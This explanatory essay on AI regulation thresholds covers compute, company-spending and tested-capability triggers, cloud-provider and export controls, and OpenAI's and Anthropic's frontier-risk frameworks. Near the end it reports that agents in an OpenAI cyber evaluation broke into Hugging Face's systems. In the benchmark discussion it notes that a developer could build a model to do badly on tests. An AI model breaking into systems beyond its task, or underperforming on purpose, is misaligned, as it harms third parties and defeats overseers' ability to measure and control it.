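# Compute and Capability Thresholds for AI, and Controls on Cloud Providers

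## What is being regulated, and at which points

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power ("compute") used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or restriction applies to the model or its developer. Governments adopted such thresholds because they wanted to put duties on the most powerful models without burdening all software developers, and they can quantify the computing power that goes into a model. The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. US export controls use a related measure, a chip's processing power, to decide which hardware needs an export licence. Because developers can rent chips instead of buying them, rule-makers have also turned to cloud providers, which rent out the machines in their data centres. In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls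 to chips that certain foreign companies use remotely.

### How a model uses compute

A large AI model consists of many numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of data, much of it from the public internet. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly with each batch of data so that the model predicts the data better. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge, and later training shapes it for use. Later training includes fine-tuning on worked examples of a task and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, people or an automatic check score the attempt, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.

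The stages use very different amounts of compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning typically uses around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a stage that uses little compute can still matter a good deal. The percentages date from 2024, and a developer can raise them by using more compute for reinforcement learning.

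A single inference, here roughly the step that produces one fragment of a word, takes far less compute than training a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and a single inference about 3 × 10¹¹, so training used as much compute as a trillion inferences. A popular model with hundreds of millions of users can run more inferences than that, and total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A rule about training compute doesn't cover inference, but a rule about chips affects training and inference because both use the same chips.

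All these figures use the floating-point operation (FLOP) as their unit. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is a rate, and people often confuse the two. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. The total applies to a model, and the rate to a chip or a cluster (a group of chips that work as one system).

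Heim and Koessler give a worked case. Nvidia's A100 chip has a processing performance of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, a developer would need to run about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. These figures assume the chips run at top speed throughout, which they don't in practice. Calculating a model's total compute from a cluster's top speed therefore requires knowing how long the cluster ran and how close to that speed it stayed.

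### The parties between the chip and the model

Several businesses are involved between the design of a chip and the release of a model, and each knows something different about how the chip is ultimately used.

| Party | What it does | What it knows about the final use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the processor; usually pays a specialist factory, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make it | Little, once the chip has gone |
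| Chip seller | Sells chips, or servers that contain them, directly or through distributors | The buyer and the delivery address |
| Data-centre operator | Runs the building, with its power, cooling and network | Its tenants and how much power they draw |
| Cloud provider | Rents out computing power in its data centres | The account holder, the bill, which chips ran and for how long |
| Reseller | Buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on | Its own customer, whom the cloud provider may never meet |
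| Developer | Trains the model and often offers it to the public | The data, the method and the purpose |
| Regulator | Writes and enforces the rule | Whatever the others report, or an inspection turns up |

One company may hold several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, runs data centres, sells cloud services and trains models. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the leading models, but *The small club of AI giants* (Hindustan Times, 2026), summarising a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, reports that they do not control chips, data centres or cloud platforms and secure their compute through long-term partnerships. A rule that covers only "cloud customers" would miss a developer that trains on its own machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating a company's internal use of its own data centre like any other provision of compute.

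Resellers create a different gap, because a cloud provider's check on its direct customer misses whoever buys the capacity from that customer. For this reason, the US rule of November 2026 covers access that a restricted company gets through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

### What a threshold attaches to, and what follows

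A drafter can attach a threshold to a model, a company or hardware, and that choice determines who has to measure whether the threshold has been crossed.

A model threshold applies to one model at a time. It can be based on training compute, which the developer can estimate before training starts, or on tested capability, such as whether the model gives real help to someone building a weapon or mounting a cyberattack. A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but a developer can test a model only after building it. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then using capability tests and other evidence to decide what safeguards each one needs.

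A company threshold is based on a firm's revenue or spending, mostly to spare small firms and universities. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a spending test with a compute test. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the version that passed the legislature covered a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The spending test applied to individual models, but in effect it sorted companies by wealth. A test based only on revenue would miss a young company that has no sales but enough funding to train a very large model.

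Hardware thresholds are based on how fast hardware can compute. They may apply to a single chip, as in US export controls, which use a measure called total processing performance, or to the combined performance of all the chips in a cluster or data centre. Heim and Koessler point out that the US executive order of 2023 had a cluster threshold as well as a model threshold, and that anyone who possessed a large enough cluster had to report it, whatever they ran on it.

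The legal consequences of crossing a threshold range from having to notify a regulator to a ban. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties don't stop the developer from training or selling, whereas a licence requirement does until an official agrees. In the United States, that decision belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A licence can also require the buyer to police its own customers. For example, a January 2026 BIS rule on chip exports to China requires the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

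A licence requirement can amount to a prohibition, depending on how the agency treats applications. In 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo, with a "presumption of denial", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Exporters could still apply, but they should have expected BIS to refuse.

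### Why the rules reach cloud providers

The argument for regulating dangerous AI through cloud providers, which are civilian businesses that rent machines to banks, hospitals and shops, starts from the hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is much easier to govern than data or algorithms. Anyone who holds a dataset or a trained model can copy it and send it across the world, whereas chips are physical objects. A cluster large enough for the most advanced models uses so much power that it is hard to hide. Its owner can deny people access to it, and others can measure its capacity. At several steps of the supply chain, only a few companies can do the work.

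There are many advanced AI chips, but a regulator would have to watch only the large sites and their operators, which are few enough to manage. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, that the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026 exceeded that of 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the figure at 17.1 million, with Nvidia supplying over 60% of the capacity, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. But chips scattered in small lots do not produce a frontier model (one at or beyond the level of the most capable existing models). In 2024 Heim and colleagues described training runs that used thousands to tens of thousands of chips in one place and cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Few companies run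 sites of that size. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reports an older Epoch AI estimate that most of the AI chips Nvidia sold between early 2022 and 2024 went to four large cloud providers.

Those operators already have records of whom they bill and, in rough technical terms, how each customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to add up the compute the run used. To learn what data the model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, an operator would need access to the customer's code and data.

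A provider can also turn away an applicant or cut off an existing customer, including one in a country where the regulator has no power to inspect or fine. No one can do this when the customer already has the chips in its own building. Heim and colleagues compare providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. They note that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can hold deposits.

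The comparison with banks is weaker where the cloud provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they are in much of frontier AI development. Counting internal use, as Heim and colleagues propose, closes the gap in the rule's wording, but the company is still checking on itself or on a partner whose success it profits from, so someone outside still has to review its checks.

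Sastry and colleagues list further limits of compute controls. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, and some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much compute at all. Controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build their own supply. Monitoring can expose private and commercial information. They advise excluding small-scale computing altogether, which also looks right on practical grounds, since providers' advantage in monitoring comes from the large size of the jobs they are looking for.

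### Safety oversight and denial

These rules have two different aims, which people tend to conflate in public debate. One is safety oversight, which means identifying anyone building a model that could do serious harm and making them test and secure it. The other is denial, which means keeping advanced compute away from rival states and their companies.

The quickest way to tell which aim a rule serves is to look at whom it covers. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on any provider whose model crosses the line, and a Chinese developer that meets them can sell in Europe. The US rule of November 2026 turns on where a customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. It applies to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. BIS (2026), announcing the rule, gave its purpose as making sure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented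 through remote computing arrangements" in third countries. (The announcement speaks of "super intelligence (SI) chips", by which it means AI chips. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence"; Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order changes the name and leaves the scope of existing law alone.)

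Cloud providers matter to denial because, by the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres outside China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

The aims call for different measures. A drafter worried about one dangerous model will want to know the total compute used to develop it or, better, what it can do. If the aim is to hold back a rival's whole industry, every chip-hour matters, including those used for inference, so the drafter will count hardware. The aims also require different things from other countries. Heim and colleagues argue that safety oversight through the cloud works only if many governments adopt it, because developers can otherwise move to wherever the checks are lightest. A government that sees cloud checks as a tool of American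 trade policy has less reason to join.

A single rule can serve both aims, but it usually serves one of them badly. The 2023 executive order required all developers above its model threshold to notify the government. It required cloud providers only to identify foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Providers had no such duties for American customers, so the government would learn of an American company's training run only if the company reported it. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record and validate domestic customers training models at that scale as well.

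## Choosing what the threshold should measure

A government that wants safety oversight has to pick a few models to cover, ideally before they hurt anyone. Drafters can't measure future harm directly, so they measure something that tends to go with it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into four groups: the developer's traits, such as head count or revenue; the compute or money used to make the model; the model's properties, such as test scores; and its impact, such as the number of users. California's governor asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047.

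Their default advice is to match the metric to the purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt small businesses by revenue. If it worries about a specific dangerous ability, it can test for that ability, and if about large-scale disruption, it can count users. Regulators in other fields already do this. The Federal Reserve supervises US banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

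### Five tests for a metric

Practical constraints, such as timing, often rule out the metric that fits the purpose best. If a law requires developers to guard a model against theft during training, they need to know before training starts that the law applies. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about rules for handling training data, which developers can hardly follow if they don't find out until the model is on the market that the rules applied.

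The metric should also be cheap to measure by an agreed method, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning. Companies decided for themselves whether that rule covered them, and many showed no sign of complying. The metric should be hard to manipulate, so that a developer can't lower the number without giving up something it values. Finally, the metric has to relate to harm in some way.

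Heim and Koessler use much the same list and add that the metric should rise with the cost of development, so that duties fall on developers who can afford them. They rate eleven metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking. The table below follows their ratings for compute, users, parameters and benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions). They did not rate company revenue or spending, and that row reflects the arguments later in this section.

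| Metric | Known before the model exists? | Cheap to measure? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to manipulate? | Related to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Yes | Yes, if they can see usage records | Yes, with a given training method | Medium |
| Company revenue or AI research spending | Yes, from accounts and budgets | Revenue yes; AI spending needs a definition | Yes, through an audit | Medium: a group can split its spending among subsidiaries | Weak |
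| Number of users | No | Yes for a hosted service; hard for a model anyone can download | Partly | Yes | Strong for accidents, weak for theft |
| Parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Medium | Low to medium |
| Benchmark scores | No | Medium | Partly | Low to medium | Medium to high |

A threshold based on parameters would be easy to check, because anyone with the model can count them, but the count can be a poor guide to capability. Some designs divide a model into parts and use only a few for each input, which raises the count without necessarily making the model more capable. Developers can also prune a finished model, removing parameters with little loss of capability. Compute already reflects the parameter count, since a larger model takes more operations to train on the same data.

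User numbers are a good guide to how many people a faulty model could affect. But they become available late, and they don't help with a model that someone steals before release. Bommasani and colleagues add that the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know how many people use it.

Of the five measures, benchmark scores are the most closely linked to harm but have the worst practical problems. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A company can also choose which tests to report, or deliberately build a model that does badly on them. Heim and Koessler's table rates such tests "medium" for ease of measurement, although their text calls the task "very challenging".

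### Compute as a first filter

Training compute does best on four of the five tests, and the dispute is over the fifth, whether it is related to harm. Heim and Koessler argue that it is, in three steps. First, researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Second, models with smaller errors tend to do better at useful tasks. Third, a model that does better at useful tasks is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and more people will rely on it, so a failure does more harm.

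The links from compute to capability and from capability to harm are both loose. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a time, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The harm an ability does depends on who wants to exploit it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", and they design their proposal around that limitation.

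They argue that a crude metric should trigger only light or provisional duties, and that burdensome, lasting ones need a better metric. They therefore propose two stages, in which crossing the threshold first triggers notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results then determine the lasting safeguards. A regulator can require some precautions at the compute threshold, such as strong security during training, provided the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment.

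The filter also excludes small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. They assume an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. Even at those prices, few universities or start-ups would cross 10²⁶ by accident.

Heim and Koessler don't want compute to decide most questions in AI law. A biased hiring tool or a model that infringes copyright does harm whatever its size. They also doubt that a compute threshold suits specialised biology tools. Data quality matters more to these tools. They generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would include a great many developers.

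A first filter should miss few dangerous models, even if it flags some harmless ones. Later tests will clear the harmless models, but they aren't run on models the filter didn't flag. Most of the serious criticism of compute thresholds is about the dangerous models they miss.

### What the critics say

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict a model's abilities from its size. She notes that no model then in use met the threshold in the 2023 US executive order, and concludes that the order rested on a belief about future models and paid too little attention to the harms of existing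 ones. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that the AI company Cohere based on her essay, warns that compute thresholds could draw safety staff away from near-term risks.

Heim and Koessler answer that the order's drafters meant to capture future models, and they think that is the right target because the abilities of a model larger than any before it are the hardest to predict. They say Hooker lacks nuance about what a compute threshold is for and misdescribes the existing rules. They answer her complaint about the empty category better than her doubts about prediction. If nobody can predict what the next larger model will do, that is a reason to examine it, but if the danger turns up in a smaller model, the threshold will miss it.

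Developers can get more ability from less training compute in several ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists fine-tuning, heavier use of compute at inference, and knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A threshold may encourage this. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier Hyperdimensional article by the policy analyst Dean Ball, argues that a compute threshold gives companies one more reason to economise on compute. Heim and Koessler treat better algorithms as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters little to a regulator who finds a dangerous model below the threshold, so their "high" rating for difficulty of circumvention looks generous.

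In the August 2024 version of their paper, Heim and Koessler expected any break in the link between compute and risk to come gradually, and they thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. A test case came the next month, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in Senate Bill 1047.

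That is a clear miss, but it does not defeat the case for compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, defends the thresholds by arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the following years to exceed the thresholds set in 2025. On this evidence, compute is still a fair way to identify the leading developers, but it is less reliable for identifying every model of theirs that should be tested.

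Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They grant that compute is the most attractive of the cost metrics, because developers can estimate it early and outsiders may be able to verify it. But they object that compute differs greatly between models for text, images and other media, that a threshold would need frequent updates, and that inference plays a growing role. Developers also now train on data produced by other models, which they say complicates the count. They add that compute does not measure how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it, both of which affect the harm it can do. They advise against using compute alone and say that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter.

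The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker to support their statement that compute is a crude proxy. All of these authors would reject a rule that used compute alone to decide which safeguards a developer needs, and all want regulators to be able to revise the threshold. They disagree about how fast the link between compute and risk is weakening, and whether a filter that misses some dangerous models is still worth having. Outside experts who commented on the draft California report were similarly divided. Some thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection of them, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws.

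A flawed filter still seems better than none, because the duties Heim and Koessler attach to it are modest and a regulator can add a second criterion to cover the models it misses.

### Regulating the company

OpenAI, which made o1-mini, also made some of the largest models of its time, so a law that covered the company would have covered o1-mini whatever its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose such a law. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and mention spending on compute as an alternative measure.

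They give several reasons for choosing the company. The group of frontier firms, which they estimate at five to ten in the United States, changes more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A rival state might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that control the company's models. Dozens of small models working together might do what one large model can. A company might also have one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows little biology, and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. The serious risk would come from combining them.

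A company trigger also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A rule that requires a safety report for each "new model" must define how large a change makes a model new, and any definition will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or running, and again when it makes a major decision that could raise the risk. They point out that US law already treats banks and insurers largely this way because financial products change quickly. By contrast, it regulates medicines one by one, and drug development is slow and changes little from year to year.

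A threshold based on company size could miss a dangerous model built by a small or new firm. Bommasani and colleagues advise against customary measures of company size. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can produce very influential models. They add that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by head count beside ordinary large businesses, while a size test would cover big firms from other industries that are only trying AI out.

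A threshold based on AI research spending would solve part of this problem. It would exclude a supermarket chain with enormous sales and a small AI team, and include a new company with a billion-dollar training budget and no sales. It would still miss a firm that builds a strong model cheaply, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. They reply that the leading firms will pose distinctive risks anyway, so a law for those firms will remain necessary even if it isn't enough. If a manageable number of smaller firms came to hold dangerous systems, a separate company-based law might cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such systems spread more widely. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination, so the two recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

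They are more confident that evasion can be dealt with. A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking, labour and bankruptcy law by treating companies under common control as one. This would also be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

A hybrid law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and impose duties on the whole company. OpenAI's small models would be covered once one of its large models crossed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this as a sensible intermediate step, though it brings back the difficulties of counting compute.

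Company-based oversight could also work by requiring developers to join an industry body. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier AI developer, and reports that the US executive branch was actively considering one. Whoever sets up such a body still has to decide which developers count as frontier developers.

### Within a year of the best

One option is to compare the capabilities of AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general capability benchmarks. They chose capability over compute or spending because it is more directly connected to risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have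 been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues' definition also covers systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. Their many co-authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani, although co-authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

Suppose the best system scored 60 on the chosen benchmarks last October and the best now scores 80. Any system that scores 60 or more today counts as frontier. If the same rule applies next year, the threshold rises to 80 without any action by the legislature. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations or dollars doesn't adjust automatically.

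To apply the definition, a regulator would have to choose the benchmarks and decide how to combine them into one ranking. It would need a dated record of the best scores, and new tests whenever the leading systems came close to full marks on the old ones. It would have to decide how many attempts, which tools and how much inference compute to allow each system, since all of these can raise the score. It would also need access to unreleased models that companies use internally, because otherwise the "best" would mean only the best released system. And it would have to test enough systems to find those above the threshold, which is expensive without a cheaper filter such as compute.

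Companies would face uncertainty too, since a developer's status would depend partly on what its rivals had achieved. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that cruder proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They warn that very few systems might remain in scope if general progress slowed, although any rival that caught up with a stalled leader would also be covered. A system that is dangerous in one specialised area could score badly on general tests and fall below the threshold, so they suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

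A relative definition has a further weakness when the purpose is safety. A model drops out of scope once it falls more than a year behind, but its capabilities don't change, so a model that could help someone build a weapon last year still can. The definition therefore suits duties for learning about the newest systems, such as audits and reporting, better than it suits safeguards against a known danger.

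The EU's AI Act already uses a relative definition, which refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as describing a group of models that changes over time, with the Act's compute figure serving as a working presumption about which models belong to it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes as the relevant capabilities do.

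### Combining metrics

Each metric has different flaws, so drafters often use two. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, or with user numbers to find the most widely used. When compute is combined with revenue, the effect depends on whether a developer must exceed both thresholds or only one, as five hypothetical cases show.

| Developer | Above the compute line? | Above the revenue line? | Covered if the law requires both? | Covered if either is enough? |
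|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company with a very large model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University consortium with a very large, harmless model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New company with rich investors, no sales and a very large model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with a small in-house model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small firm with a compact model that has a dangerous ability | No | No | No | No |

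If the law applies only to developers that cross both thresholds, it leaves out the consortium, as a revenue test is meant to do. But it also leaves out the new company, which looks the same as the consortium on these two measures. If crossing either threshold is enough, the law covers the new company, but also the consortium and the supermarket. Brundage and colleagues mention that letting technically competent officials grant exemptions quickly could reduce such errors. An official can exempt the consortium after looking at its model, but can't easily add a company that the law leaves out.

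Replacing revenue with actual or planned spending on AI research would classify the first four cases better. The established company and the new one both spend heavily, while the supermarket doesn't, and the consortium probably spends less than $1 billion a year. No version of the threshold covers the small firm with the compact model, and a regulator would discover the danger only if someone tested what the model can do.

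## Thresholds set on tested capability

To cover a small firm's compact but dangerous model, a law needs a threshold based on what models can do in tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have classified their models this way for several years, under safety policies they wrote themselves, and their experience gives a fair idea of how a legal threshold might work.

### Building a capability threshold

To set a capability threshold, a developer names a harm, describes the ability that would make it likely, chooses tests that stand in for that ability, picks a score, and decides what safeguards a model needs once it reaches that score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all these steps.

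OpenAI limits the framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks an area only if AI could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and existing tools could not already do the same damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because its harms didn't fit the definition.

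For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes who might do the harm and what currently hinders them. In biology, it thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory skill, much of which scientists learn by doing and rarely write down. A model therefore reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

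Developers can't test this by asking novices to make a weapon, so OpenAI asks the model to troubleshoot laboratory work and compares its answers with those of experts. A model that reaches the threshold needs more protection. The table shows the results that the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports for Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026.

| Test | Basis of the mark | Mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
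|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten know-how (60 questions) | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

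The last column counts every refusal as a success, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions and a refusal hides whether the model knew the answer. This gives a cautious upper estimate, on which Astra reached three of the four marks. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology as a precaution, and accepts that laboratory studies with real novices could change the conclusion.

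A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence, can order a deeper study, and makes a recommendation that senior management accepts or rejects. Judgement plays a larger part at the next level, "Critical", where a model could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat. OpenAI has four tests for this level. It describes setting a mark as "difficult" for three of them, and set those marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of the mark on all four tests.

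The final step is to attach safeguards. At High, OpenAI must have them in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, because even before release someone could steal a dangerous model or the model could act on its own. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### From High to Critical

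In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's concern at this level is that such a model would let attackers do much more of what they already do. The Critical level concerns new kinds of attack. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) and turn them into working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal.

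OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold.

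Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days in the process.

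OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised, but the rules barred them from offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

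This is impressive, but it doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also reports tests by an outside security firm, Irregular, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A cautious developer can treat the threshold as crossed on evidence like this, and OpenAI was probably right to do so. A court would find it harder to decide whether Astra had legally crossed it, especially as OpenAI is withholding the product names and the details of the attacks while the flaws may remain unpatched.

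OpenAI then released Astra with split access. The general version refuses most advanced cyber work. A small group of testers got that capability first, and a vetted-access programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. The general version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its monitors might also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

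OpenAI did not halt all development, though a strict reading of the 2025 framework might suggest that it should have. It had paused some frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training. OpenAI restarted its large paused training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

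The framework had also promised an update before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI therefore had the model that needed the new standard before it had finished writing the standard.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons and CB-2 covers help with new ones, so they correspond loosely to High and Critical in OpenAI's biology category. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. OpenAI placed Astra at about the same point on its own scale.

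Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 in 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the document that defines the levels. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes the new wording in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old definition was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires that the model could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new test strictly harder to meet and objects that it treats a shortage of top specialists as the only obstacle that counts.

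The objection seems right about the wording, and it soon mattered. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross CB-2. It also said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Under the old definition, that kind of help might well have been enough to cross the threshold.

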